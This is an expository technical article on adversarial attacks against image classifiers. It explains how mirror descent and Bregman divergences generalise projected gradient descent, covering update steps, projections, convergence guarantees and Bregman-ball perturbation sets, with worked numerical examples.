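# Adversarial attacks by mirror descent: how the Bregman divergence shapes the step, the projection and the perturbation set

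## Adversarial examples, perturbation sets and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, often by a change too small for a person to notice. An adversarial attack is the search for such an input. Most attacks on image classifiers are a form of constrained optimisation, in which the attacker fixes a set of permitted changes and then moves within that set towards inputs on which the model does badly. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses Euclidean distance. Mirror descent, which Nemirovski and Yudin introduced in 1983, generalises PGD to a family of distance-like functions called Bregman divergences. Changing the divergence can alter how the attacker moves, which changes are permitted, or both.

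Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the first adversarial examples for deep networks. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and the altered image was always close to the original. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise about sixteen times larger left about half the digits correctly classified. The damage therefore depends on the direction of the change, and an attacker needs a method for finding harmful directions. The problem remains after more than a decade of work on defences. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

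### The loss and its gradient

An image is represented as a vector x of n numbers between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, n is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. A classifier with weights θ assigns a probability to each possible label. The loss l(x, y; θ) measures how badly the classifier does on x when the true label is y. It is usually the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to y, so a confident correct answer has a loss near zero.

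An attack holds θ fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, whereas training holds the images fixed and changes θ to lower it. The attacker needs the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓl, a vector of n numbers that give the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. A high loss is only a proxy for a wrong answer, but a good one. With two classes, the model errs exactly when the cross-entropy exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, because the true label's probability is then below one half.

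### Perturbation sets and norms

Without a limit on the change, the attacker could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. The limit is the perturbation set S(x): the altered inputs x′ that the attacker may choose from when the clean input is x. Usually S(x) is a ball, meaning all the x′ whose difference δ = x′ − x has a size of at most some radius ε. The size comes from one of the ℓp norms,

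‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where the ℓ∞ norm is the limit as p grows. The table measures one small vector, δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0.12), in the three common norms. Beside each is the radius that researchers typically use on images, as given in *Mind the box* (2021), a paper on ℓ1 attacks.

| Norm | What it computes | Size of δ | Typical ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.19 | 12 |
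| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute change | 0.12 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |

These radii look very different because the norms combine changes across pixels in different ways, and neither set contains the other. An attacker limited to the ℓ∞ ball can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031 each, which gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, well outside the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. An attacker limited to the ℓ2 ball can change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ ball permits.

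Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image. The perturbation set is therefore the part of the ball inside the box [0,1]ⁿ. According to *Mind the box*, the box cuts away the most in the ℓ1 case, where the radius is large.

### Adversarial training as a minimum of a maximum

If attacks are a search for the worst input in S(x), a natural defence is to train on those worst inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put both tasks in one formula:

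min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ ∈ S(x) of l(x′, y; θ) ],

where E is the average over the data. The inner problem, the maximum, is the attack: given the current weights, find the permitted input with the highest loss. The outer problem is training: choose weights for which even that loss is low. In practice a training step takes a batch of images, runs an attack on each, and updates the weights using the loss at the attacked images in place of the clean ones.

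Danskin's theorem explains why this update can lower the adversarial loss even though the worst input changes with θ. Under suitable smoothness conditions, the gradient of a maximum is the gradient of the inner function at the maximising point, so one can find x′, treat it as fixed and differentiate. These conditions fail for many neural networks, which have kinks, and the attack finds x′ only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

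If the inner maximum is small for some image, no input in S(x) fools the model, whatever method the attacker uses. This guarantee requires the true maximum, but the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, note that the exact solution is very hard to find and that gradient methods only approximate it. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that no input in S(x) fools the model. Robust accuracy is the share of test images on which no permitted change causes an error. Salvatore and colleagues point out that any figure measured with real attacks is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might find errors that those attacks missed.

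Mądry and colleagues found evidence that PGD comes close to the maximum loss in the ball. For each of several images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points in the ball. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, although the local maxima were far apart. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The experiment can't rule out a rare higher maximum, as they acknowledged, and all the runs used the same geometry.

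*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) records that adversarial training was at first impractical because each example required a computationally intensive constrained optimisation. By 2017 Mądry and colleagues had used adversarial training to produce a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images attacked with 20 steps of PGD at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 98 models published between 2018 and 2024 at the same radius. The most robust kept 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks, but its accuracy on clean images was 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best model trained without any defence. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% accuracy under attack for a randomised network without adversarial training, but this is hard to compare with the 75.28%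 because it was measured with a version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models.

### Projected gradient descent with an ℓ2 ball

PGD alternates between an unconstrained gradient ascent step and a projection back onto the perturbation set. Let xᵗ be the current point, starting from x⁰ = x or a random point of S(x), and let η > 0 be the step size. For an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, one round goes as follows.

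1. Compute the gradient g = ∇ₓl(xᵗ, y; θ).
2. Move along it: u = xᵗ + ηg.
3. Project u onto the ball, which means replacing it with the nearest point of the ball in Euclidean distance. If ‖u − x‖₂ ≤ ε, u stays where it is. Otherwise the nearest point lies on the straight line from u back to x, at distance ε from x: v = x + ε(u − x)/‖u − x‖₂.
4. Clip each pixel of v to [0,1]: values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. The result is xᵗ⁺¹.

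Clipping can't push the point out of the ball, because the clean image is already inside the box and clipping a pixel only moves it closer to its clean value. Many attackers rescale the gradient in the second step so that η alone sets the length of the move. For ℓ∞ balls, Mądry and colleagues used only the signs of the gradient's entries.

As an example, let x = (0.9, 0.5) be a two-pixel image, and let a toy model give the true label the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where the score is s = 3.1 − 4x₁ + 3x₂. The model is right whenever s is positive. At x the score is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Take ε = 0.25 and η = 0.5.

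The gradient is (1.08, −0.81), so the loss rises if the first pixel gets brighter and the second darker. The gradient step gives u = (1.44, 0.10), which is 0.67 away from x and outside the ball. Projection multiplies the change by 0.25/0.67 and gives v = (1.10, 0.35). The first pixel is now brighter than white, so clipping gives x¹ = (1.00, 0.35). The score there is 0.15 and the probability of the true label is 0.54, so the model still classifies the image correctly, although the loss has doubled to 0.62.

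The attack also leaves some of the allowed distance unused, since the clipped point lies only 0.18 from x and the ball allows 0.25. Projecting and then clipping always yields a permitted point, but not always the one nearest to u. To find the nearest one, the attacker has to shrink the change less before clipping, so that the clipped point lies exactly 0.25 from x. This gives (1.00, 0.27), where the score is −0.09 and the model is wrong. Repeating the simpler method of projecting and then clipping with the same η fails, because the iterates settle near (1.00, 0.34), where the score is still positive. With η = 0.02 the simpler method succeeds, reaching about (1.00, 0.29) after nine steps. S(x) therefore contained an adversarial example, but whether the attacker found it depended on the step size and on how exactly the projection was done.

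### Ascent and descent

The name "projected gradient descent" is awkward here because the attack increases the loss. The name comes from optimisation, where texts minimise a function f by subtracting its gradient, x − η∇f(x). An attacker maximises the loss l by adding its gradient. The two updates are the same when f = −l, and Mądry and colleagues accordingly describe their attack as PGD on the negative loss. The signs are easy to confuse when both conventions appear together, as in a table in Leghettas and Püschel's *Learning Bregman Divergences with Application to Robustness*, which lists the general mirror descent update with −η∇f and their own attack with +η∇l.

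From here on, we write attacks as ascent steps. The attacker wants to raise the loss l, so every step adds η∇l, where η is positive. Formulas for minimising f in optimisation texts apply with f = −l. The projection does not change, since it minimises a distance in either case.

### Why the choice of S(x) matters

Adversarial training is meant to make a model robust only on the set S(x). A model may be perfectly robust there and still fail on an input just outside it. Enlarging the set doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough set includes images that no classifier could get right. In the extreme case given by Mądry and colleagues, an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey.

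Image corruptions, meaning natural degradations such as blur, fog or lowered contrast, show the difficulty well. Leghettas and Püschel put a typical corrupted image at an ℓ2 distance of around 10 from the clean one. On CIFAR-10 that averages out at about 46 grey levels of 255 per value. A person can usually still tell what a blurred or washed-out picture shows. Noise of the same size would probably leave it unrecognisable, and noise is what an ℓ2 attack with that radius tends to find. They add that adversarial training fails to converge on such large balls, so researchers who want robustness to corruptions train with radii near 0.1, a hundredth of the distance at which the corruptions lie. (Such training does help against some corruptions anyway.)

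Signal processing researchers have long complained that Euclidean distance doesn't match appearance. In *Mean Squared Error*, Wang and Bovik (2009) altered a photograph of Einstein in several ways that all gave nearly the same squared error, and so nearly the same ℓ2 distance. They scored the results with the structural similarity index, which is designed to follow human perception and equals 1 for identical images. An overall shift in brightness scored 0.99 and a contrast stretch 0.93, while random noise scored 0.58. Blur scored 0.64, close to the noise, so some natural corruptions also look harmful at a given distance. Rotating the picture slightly produced almost twice the squared error of the noise but, in their judgement, a negligible loss of quality.

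Changing p or ε does not fix this, as another of Wang and Bovik's examples shows. They added 20 grey levels to every pixel of an image, then made a second version in which they randomly added or subtracted 20 at each pixel. The first looks like the original in slightly brighter light and scores 0.98, while the second is visibly noisy and scores 0.40. Every pixel changes by the same amount in both, so the two changes have the same size in every ℓp norm, and any ℓp ball around the original contains both images or neither. An attacker who wants a perturbation set that includes the brighter image but not the noisy one needs a different way of measuring change.

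## Bregman divergences and the mirror descent update

A Bregman divergence measures how far a point x′ lies from a point x by means of a convex function. Lev Bregman, a Soviet mathematician, introduced the idea in 1967 in a paper on finding points common to several convex sets. The user first picks a base function h, which must be differentiable and strictly convex: between any two points of its graph, the graph runs below the straight line that joins them. The divergence is then

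D(x′‖x) = h(x′) − h(x) − ⟨∇h(x), x′ − x⟩,

where ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products aᵢbᵢ.

In one dimension, D(x′‖x) is the vertical gap at x′ between the graph of h and its tangent at x. *Bregman Voronoi Diagrams* (Boissonnat, Nielsen and Nock, 2007) proves the same for any number of dimensions, with a tangent hyperplane in place of the line. The more sharply h curves, the faster its graph rises above the tangent, so a move of a given length has a larger divergence where h is strongly curved.

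For a single pixel with brightness x > 0 and h(x) = −log x, the slope is −1/x and the Bregman divergence is D(x′‖x) = x′/x − 1 − log(x′/x), which depends only on the ratio of the two brightnesses. The divergence is 0.307 when the pixel brightens from 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.027 when it brightens from 0.4 to 0.5, although both changes have size 0.1 in every ℓp norm.

### Properties of the divergence

D(x′‖x) is never negative, and it is zero only when x′ = x. For the proof, take a point part of the way from x to x′, at x + t(x′ − x) with t between 0 and 1. Convexity keeps h at this point on or below the chord, so

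[h(x + t(x′ − x)) − h(x)] / t ≤ h(x′) − h(x).

As t shrinks to zero, the left side tends to ⟨∇h(x), x′ − x⟩. Moving that term to the right gives D(x′‖x) ≥ 0. If x′ ≠ x, strict convexity at the midpoint m = ½(x + x′) gives h(m) < ½h(x) + ½h(x′), while D(m‖x) ≥ 0 gives h(m) ≥ h(x) + ½⟨∇h(x), x′ − x⟩. Combining these gives D(x′‖x) > 0.

With x fixed, the divergence is h(x′) minus an affine function of x′, so it is strictly convex in x′, and a projection that minimises it over a convex set has at most one solution. The divergence may not be convex in its second argument, x. For h(x) = −log x, the lecture notes *Bregman Divergence and Mirror Descent* give the second derivative of D(x′‖x) with respect to x as (2x′/x − 1)/x², which is negative when x > 2x′.

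A Bregman divergence is not a distance in the strict sense. The triangle inequality fails even in the Euclidean case, because the divergence there is a squared distance. With h(x) = x²/2, the divergence between 0 and 2 is 2, but the two halves of the journey, from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, add up to only ½ + ½ = 1. What holds instead is an exact identity for any three points,

D(z‖x) = D(z‖y) + D(y‖x) + ⟨∇h(y) − ∇h(x), z − y⟩,

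which one can check by writing out the three divergences. In the Euclidean case it is the law of cosines.

Most Bregman divergences are also asymmetric. With h = −log x, doubling a pixel's brightness has a divergence of 0.307 and halving it again has one of 0.193. The only exceptions come from quadratic base functions, at least when h is twice differentiable. Suppose D(x′‖x) = D(x‖x′) for every pair of points. Writing out both sides and collecting terms gives

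2h(x′) − 2h(x) = ⟨∇h(x) + ∇h(x′), x′ − x⟩.

If D is symmetric, differentiating D(x, x′) = D(x′, x) with respect to x′ gives ∇h(x′) − ∇h(x) = ∇²h(x′)(x′ − x), where ∇²h is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Differentiating again, with respect to x, gives ∇²h(x) = ∇²h(x′). The Hessian is therefore the same matrix P everywhere, and h is ½xᵀPx plus a linear term and a constant, both of which cancel out of D. An attacker who wants a symmetric divergence is therefore limited to quadratic base functions. *Generalising maximum mean discrepancy* (2026) extends this result to infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces and notes that it fails in some other function spaces.

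### The four steps of mirror descent

Gradient ascent adds a multiple of the gradient to the image, even though the two are different kinds of object. If the image x is in units of brightness, the gradient is in units of loss per unit of brightness. The gradient belongs to the dual space, the space of linear functions that take a displacement and return a change in the loss. Euclidean geometry has a standard way to identify the two spaces, but other geometries do not. Mirror descent therefore maps the point into the dual space, takes the gradient step there, and maps the result back. Bubeck's monograph *Convex Optimization* (2014) credits this method to Nemirovski and Yudin. Their 1983 book is the usual reference, although Nemirovski (2012), in *Mirror Descent Algorithms for Large-Scale Deterministic and Stochastic Convex Optimization*, dates the general scheme to 1979.

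Here g is the gradient ∇ₓl(xᵗ, y; θ) and S is the perturbation set, which must now be convex. One round of mirror descent in ascent form goes as follows.

1. Apply the mirror map: z = ∇h(xᵗ).
2. Take the gradient step in the dual space: w = z + ηg.
3. Apply the inverse map: u = (∇h)⁻¹(w).
4. Take the Bregman projection onto S: xᵗ⁺¹ is the point x′ of S with the smallest D(x′‖u).

The inverse map is well defined only if different points have different gradients. Strict convexity ensures this, since ⟨∇h(x′) − ∇h(x), x′ − x⟩ equals D(x′‖x) + D(x‖x′), which is positive unless the points coincide. Bubeck adds two conditions. First, ∇h must take every possible value, so that the inverse map is defined at every dual point. The function −log x violates this condition because its gradient, −1/x, is negative for every positive x. At a brightness of x = 0.5, the mirror map gives −2. If ηg = 0.5, the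 dual point moves to −1.5 and the inverse map returns a brightness of 0.67. If ηg = 3, the dual point moves to 1, which corresponds to no positive brightness. Second, the norm of ∇h must go to infinity at the boundary of the domain of h, which guarantees that the projection exists and stays off that boundary.

The inverse map is itself a gradient. The Fenchel conjugate of h is

h*(z) = max over x of { ⟨z, x⟩ − h(x) },

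and the maximum occurs where z = ∇h(x), that is, at x = (∇h)⁻¹(z). By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of this maximum with respect to z is the maximising x, so ∇h* = (∇h)⁻¹. The practical question is whether h* has a simple formula. If it does, the third step costs next to nothing. Otherwise, the attacker has to solve an optimisation problem at every iteration just to get back to an image.

### The same update in one line

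Beck and Teboulle (2003), in *Mirror descent and nonlinear projected subgradient methods for convex optimization*, called the original scheme "somewhat hard to understand or even to motivate". They showed that it solves a simple problem at each step. For an attack, the problem is

xᵗ⁺¹ = argmax over x′ in S of { ⟨g, x′ − xᵗ⟩ − D(x′‖xᵗ)/η }.

The first term is the rise in loss that the gradient predicts for a move to x′. This linear prediction is only reliable near xᵗ, so the second term penalizes distance from xᵗ, measured by the Bregman divergence. A larger η weakens this penalty, which makes the step longer.

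To prove that the two forms agree, start from the projection. The dual step means that ∇h(u) = ∇h(xᵗ) + ηg. Expand the quantity that the projection minimises and put everything that does not involve x′ into a constant:

D(x′‖u) = h(x′) − ⟨∇h(u), x′⟩ + constant
= h(x′) − ⟨∇h(xᵗ), x′⟩ − η⟨g, x′⟩ + constant
= D(x′‖xᵗ) − η⟨g, x′ − xᵗ⟩ + constant.

The constant changes from line to line but never depends on x′. Minimising the last line is the same as maximising η⟨g, x′ − xᵗ⟩ − D(x′‖xᵗ), and dividing by η gives the one-line form.

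The one-line form is slightly more general because it does not use u. If S is closed, bounded and inside the domain of h, the maximum exists even when the inverse map is undefined at the point reached by the step, as can happen when h(x) = −log x and the step is long.

### The Euclidean case is projected gradient descent

Let h(x) = ½‖x‖², half the squared ℓ2 norm. Its gradient is ∇h(x) = x, so the mirror map leaves every point where it is, and so does its inverse. The divergence is

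D(x′‖x) = ½‖x′‖² − ½‖x‖² − ⟨x, x′ − x⟩ = ½‖x′ − x‖².

Now run the four steps. The mirror map gives z = xᵗ, the gradient step gives w = xᵗ + ηg, and the inverse map gives u = xᵗ + ηg. The projection picks the point of S that minimises ½‖x′ − u‖², which is the nearest point in Euclidean distance. This is PGD exactly. Farina (2025), in *Projected gradient descent and mirror descent*, reaches the same conclusion from the one-line form by completing the square:

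½‖x′ − (xᵗ + ηg)‖² = ½‖x′ − xᵗ‖² − η⟨g, x′ − xᵗ⟩ + ½η²‖g‖².

The last term does not involve x′, so the nearest point to xᵗ + ηg also solves the one-line problem.

The equivalence holds for the exact projection onto S, which reached the adversarial point in the two-pixel example. It does not hold for the shortcut of projecting onto the ball and then clipping, which did not reach it. Rescaling the gradient to a fixed length stays within the scheme, since it only changes η from step to step.

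### A quadratic base function preconditions the step

Now let h(x) = ½xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric positive definite matrix, meaning that vᵀPv > 0 for every non-zero v. The mirror map multiplies by P and the inverse map multiplies by P⁻¹. The conjugate, as *On geodesic triangles with right angles in a dually flat space* (2019) records, is ½zᵀP⁻¹z. Before projection the step is

u = P⁻¹(Pxᵗ + ηg) = xᵗ + ηP⁻¹g,

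which optimisers call a preconditioned gradient step. The divergence is D(x′‖x) = ½(x′ − x)ᵀP(x′ − x), half the squared Mahalanobis distance, and the projection finds the point of S nearest to u in that distance. If P is diagonal, each pixel simply gets its own step size. Off-diagonal entries make the cost of changing one pixel depend on what happens to the others.

Such entries can distinguish a uniform brightening from noise, which no ℓp norm could do in Wang and Bovik's example. For two pixels, let P have 5 in both diagonal entries and −4 in the other two. Raising both pixels by 0.1 then has a divergence of 0.01, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 has a divergence of 0.09. In the two-pixel attack, the gradient was (1.08, −0.81), and a Euclidean step brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. With this P, the direction P⁻¹g is (0.24, 0.03). The second pixel gets slightly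 brighter, against the sign of its gradient, because P penalizes moving the pixels in opposite directions more than moving them together. The loss still rises, since ⟨g, P⁻¹g⟩ is positive for any positive definite P.

The table sets out the two quadratic cases and, for comparison, the logarithmic function on a single pixel.

| Base function | Mirror map | Inverse map | Point before projection | D(x′‖x) |
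|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½‖x‖² | x | z | x + ηg | ½‖x′ − x‖² |
| ½xᵀPx | Px | P⁻¹z | x + ηP⁻¹g | ½(x′ − x)ᵀP(x′ − x) |
| −log x | −1/x | −1/z | x/(1 − ηxg), if ηxg < 1 | x′/x − 1 − log(x′/x) |

A quadratic h does not take the attacker very far from PGD. If v = P^(1/2)x is a linearly transformed image, then mirror descent on x is the same as ordinary PGD on v, with the perturbation set transformed in the same way. Rebeschini, in *Non-Euclidean Settings. Mirror Descent Methods*, compares the scheme with Newton's method, which uses the same kind of step but takes P from the curvature of the objective at each point. Mirror descent takes its curvature from h. For a short step and a twice differentiable h,

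u ≈ xᵗ + η[∇²h(xᵗ)]⁻¹g,

so a non-quadratic h acts as a preconditioner that changes with the image. With −log x the inverse Hessian is x², and dark pixels move much less than bright ones. Raskutti and Mukherjee (2013), in *The information geometry of mirror descent*, prove an exact version of this for unconstrained updates. In the coordinates of the dual space, mirror descent multiplies the gradient by an inverse Hessian, that of h*, at every step, whatever its length. The algorithm gets this effect without computing any second derivatives.

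### Convergence on convex problems

Optimisation theory gives mirror descent strong guarantees when it minimises a convex function f over a closed, bounded, convex set. The guarantees depend on a norm, which the analyst may choose freely, and on its dual norm ‖g‖⁎, the largest value of ⟨g, v⟩ over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other. Let G be an upper bound on the dual norm of the gradient of f. Let h be strongly convex with constant ρ > 0 in the chosen norm, so that D(x′‖x) ≥ (ρ/2)‖x′ − x‖². If x* is a minimiser, Beck and Teboulle prove that with a suitable step size the best of the first t iterates has an error of at most

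G √(2D(x*‖x⁰) / (ρt)).

Halving this bound takes four times as many steps. The number of pixels n does not appear in the formula, but G, ρ or the divergence can depend on it.

Suppose, for instance, that no entry of the gradient exceeds 1 in size and that the feasible set is the ℓ1 ball of radius 1 around x⁰. In the Euclidean case, ρ is 1 and D(x*‖x⁰) is at most ½, but G can be as large as √n, so the bound is √(n/t). If h is strongly convex in the ℓ1 norm instead, G bounds the gradient's ℓ∞ norm and equals 1 for any number of pixels. The choice of h must also keep D(x*‖x⁰)/ρ small. The Kullback–Leibler divergence meets this requirement for probability vectors. Beck and Teboulle also describe an earlier choice by Ben-Tal and colleagues, half the squared ℓp norm with p = 1 + 1/log n, which is about 1.12 for a CIFAR-10-sized image. Bubeck gives the resulting rate on the ℓ1 ball as √(log n/t),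 up to a constant. With n = 3,072, √n is 55 and √(log n) is 2.8.

A poor match between h and the feasible set can therefore greatly reduce efficiency. Nemirovski estimates that the loss can be a factor of order √(n/log n), around 20 for such an image, whether one uses Euclidean geometry on an ℓ1 ball or ℓ1 geometry on a Euclidean ball. The ℓ∞ ball, a standard perturbation set for images, is worse, and Nemirovski calls its geometry "intrinsically bad". If h is strongly convex in the ℓ∞ norm with constant 1, the range of its values over the unit box is at least n/2. For non-smooth convex functions on this set, no method that relies on local information can achieve a convergence rate independent of n.

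Mirror descent converges faster when the function is smooth. A function is β-smooth if moving from x to x′ changes its gradient by at most β‖x′ − x‖ in the dual norm. For a convex, β-smooth f and η ≤ ρ/β, Farina proves that the error after t steps is at most D(x*‖x⁰)/(ηt), which falls in proportion to 1/t. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, prove a tighter bound, with D(x*‖x⁰) − D(x*‖xᵗ) in the numerator. Since the error cannot be negative, this bound implies that no iterate is further from a minimiser, in divergence, than x⁰.

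### Convergence on a neural network's loss

An attacker minimises f = −l, so all of these guarantees apply only if the loss l is concave in the image. Even in the two-pixel model, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ) with a score s that is linear in x, so the attack maximises a convex function rather than a concave one. The loss of a deep network is generally neither convex nor concave.

Farina's proof that each step makes progress still applies, because it uses smoothness but not convexity. For η ≤ ρ/β, a mirror descent step raises the loss by at least (ρ/2η)‖xᵗ⁺¹ − xᵗ‖². The loss cannot rise by more than Δ, the gap between its starting value and its maximum on S. Summing the gains over T steps shows that at least one step has length at most √(2ηΔ/(ρT)), and that the steps must eventually become very short.

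If the update does not move from a point xᵗ where h is differentiable, the one-line form implies that ⟨g, x′ − xᵗ⟩ ≤ 0 for every x′ in S. No permitted direction raises the loss to first order, so xᵗ is a stationary point. It could be the global maximum over the perturbation set, a lower local maximum or a saddle point. This guarantee assumes a smooth loss, which networks with kinks do not have. Some theory exists for non-smooth objectives. *On the Convergence Rate of Stochastic Mirror Descent for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2018) also deals only with convergence to stationary points, and measures how close a candidate is to stationarity with a Bregman divergence.

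In practice an attack stops when its steps are short but not zero, and a short step is harder to interpret than a zero step. *Taming Nonconvex Stochastic Mirror Descent with General Bregman Divergence* (2024) compares three measures of stationarity. A value of zero on any of them implies a stationary point, but the paper stresses that the practical question is what a small value means. A small value can be uninformative when the gradient of h diverges at the boundary. With h(x) = −log x and ηg = 0.5, a pixel at 0.5 moves to 0.67, while a pixel at 0.01 moves only to 0.01005, even though the loss is equally sensitive to both.

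*Spurious Stationarity and Hardness Results for Bregman Proximal-Type Algorithms* (2024) shows that mirror descent and related methods can get trapped near boundary points that are not stationary. In one non-convex example, these methods move from an ordinary interior point towards such a boundary point, whereas Euclidean projected gradient steps move towards the global minimum. *On exploration of an interior mirror descent flow* (2025) discusses an unconstrained counterexample in which the usual Bregman measure tends to zero as the iterate goes to infinity. A bounded perturbation set rules out this second problem, but an attack can still encounter the first because black pixels lie on the boundary.

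An attacker can test for a false stop by computing the maximum of ⟨g, x′ − xᵗ⟩ over x′ in S, which is zero exactly when xᵗ is stationary and does not depend on h. For an ℓ∞ ball, the attacker can compute this maximum in one pass over the image by setting each pixel to the upper end of its permitted range where the gradient is positive and to the lower end where it is negative.

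## The Bregman ball as a perturbation set

An attack can use a Bregman divergence in the loss it maximizes, in the step that updates the image, or in the constraint that defines the permitted images. In the literature, a "Bregman" or "KL" attack may use the divergence in any of these ways, but only the third changes what it means for a model to be robust.

### Loss, step and set

In the loss, the divergence compares outputs of the classifier. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, searches a norm ball for the image x′ that maximises KL(p(x)‖p(x′)), where p(x) is the model's vector of class probabilities for x. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* that the KL divergence is the Bregman divergence of negative entropy. Ordinary cross-entropy is also an example, since it equals the KL divergence from the one-hot label to p(x′). Virtual adversarial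 training, which needs no labels, also raises a KL divergence between outputs.

Wu and colleagues run sign-gradient PGD in a norm ball, so the pixels keep their usual geometry. The KL objective is at its minimum of zero when x′ = x, so its gradient vanishes there and an attack started from the clean image would never move. Their algorithm therefore begins by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.

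The divergence supplies the mirror map used in the step. If S(x) is fixed, the highest loss in S(x) does not depend on h. A different mirror map sends the attack along a different path, possibly to a different local maximum, which can change the measured robust accuracy but not the true robust accuracy.

An experiment by Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, shows how much the search alone can matter. They did not use mirror descent. They added a term to the attack's objective that rewards spending the perturbation budget on pixels to which the model is sensitive, and left the perturbation set exactly as it was. Across ten robust models, the success rate rose by 2.52 to 17.70 percentage points over the best of the baselines that searched the same set. The models had not become any weaker, so the baselines had overstated their robustness by at least that much. (A specialised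 ℓ1 attack was stronger still in a separate comparison.)

The remaining possibility is to define the perturbation set by the divergence, as a Bregman ball intersected with the pixel range:

S(x) = {x′ in [0,1]ⁿ : D(x′‖x) ≤ ε}.

The choice of perturbation set changes the true worst case. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) describe perturbation sets in general with a threat function d(x, δ), which scores a change δ to the image x. The attacker may use any δ that scores at most ε. An ℓp norm ignores both x and which directions would turn the image into something else. The paper shows four altered versions of a photograph of a rose hip, each with a change of ℓ∞ size 240/255. Noise, motion blur and oversaturation leave a recognisable rose hip, while the fourth change turns it into another class. A classifier that labels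 the original correctly and keeps that label on the whole ℓ∞ ball of that radius must get the fourth image wrong. Muthukumar and colleagues build their own threat function from directions towards training images of other classes. A Bregman ball also makes the perturbation set depend on both the image and the direction of the change.

Leghettas and Püschel use the same learned base function for the ball and the step, and keep cross-entropy as the loss. Their attack therefore differs from ordinary PGD in both the perturbation set and the search method, so comparing the two attacks doesn't isolate the effect of either change.

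### The shape of the ball

The divergence is convex in x′, so the ball is convex, as Cayton (2008) notes in *Fast Nearest Neighbor Retrieval for Bregman Divergences*. Any weighted average of two permitted altered images is therefore also permitted.

With h(x) = ½‖x‖², the condition D ≤ ε becomes ½‖x′ − x‖² ≤ ε, which is an ℓ2 ball of radius √(2ε), so the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 corresponds to ε = 0.125. With h(x) = ½xᵀPx, the ball is an ellipsoid. The two-pixel matrix from the previous section, with 5 on the diagonal and −4 elsewhere, has eigenvalue 1 for changing both pixels by equal amounts and 9 for changing them by opposite amounts, so its ellipse is three times as long in the first direction as in the second. The shape and size of both balls are the same for every clean image.

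Other base functions give balls that vary with their centre. *A Cramér-Rao Type Bound for Bayesian Risk with Bregman Loss* (2020) writes any divergence from a twice differentiable h as a quadratic form in x′ − x, with a matrix that depends on both points. By Taylor's theorem, with δ = x′ − x,

D(x′‖x) = δᵀ [ ∫₀¹ (1 − t) ∇²h(x + tδ) dt ] δ.

As δ shrinks, the matrix in brackets tends to ½H, where H = ∇²h(x) is the Hessian at the clean image. So D ≈ ½δᵀHδ, and for small ε the ball is close to an ellipsoid with semi-axes of length √(2ε/λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of H.

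### Generalised KL divergence on pixels

Pixel values are non-negative but do not sum to 1, so the version of the KL divergence for them has two extra terms:

D(x′‖x) = Σ [x′ᵢ log(x′ᵢ/xᵢ) − x′ᵢ + xᵢ],

with base function h(x) = Σ (xᵢ log xᵢ − xᵢ). The Hessian is diagonal with entries 1/xᵢ. A single pixel, if the attacker leaves the others alone, can therefore move by about √(2εxᵢ). A pixel at 0.81 can move nine times as far as one at 0.01, because √0.81 is nine times √0.01.

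The table gives this approximate reach √(2ε/h″(x)) for four base functions with ε = 0.002.

| Base function for one pixel | h″(x) | Reach at 0.01 | Reach at 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½x² | 1 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| x log x − x | 1/x | 0.0063 | 0.057 |
| −log x | 1/x² | 0.00063 | 0.051 |
| x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x) | 1/(x(1 − x)) | 0.0063 | 0.025 |

The function in the last row treats black and white alike and lets mid-grey pixels move furthest. Raskutti and Mukherjee list its second derivative as the Fisher information of the Bernoulli distribution, and that of the KL function as the Fisher information of the Poisson. A Poisson count with mean λ has standard deviation √λ, so if pixel values were proportional to the light that reached the sensor, the KL ball would allow each pixel a change proportional to its photon noise. Most image files store a non-linear function of the light, so the match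 is rough in practice.

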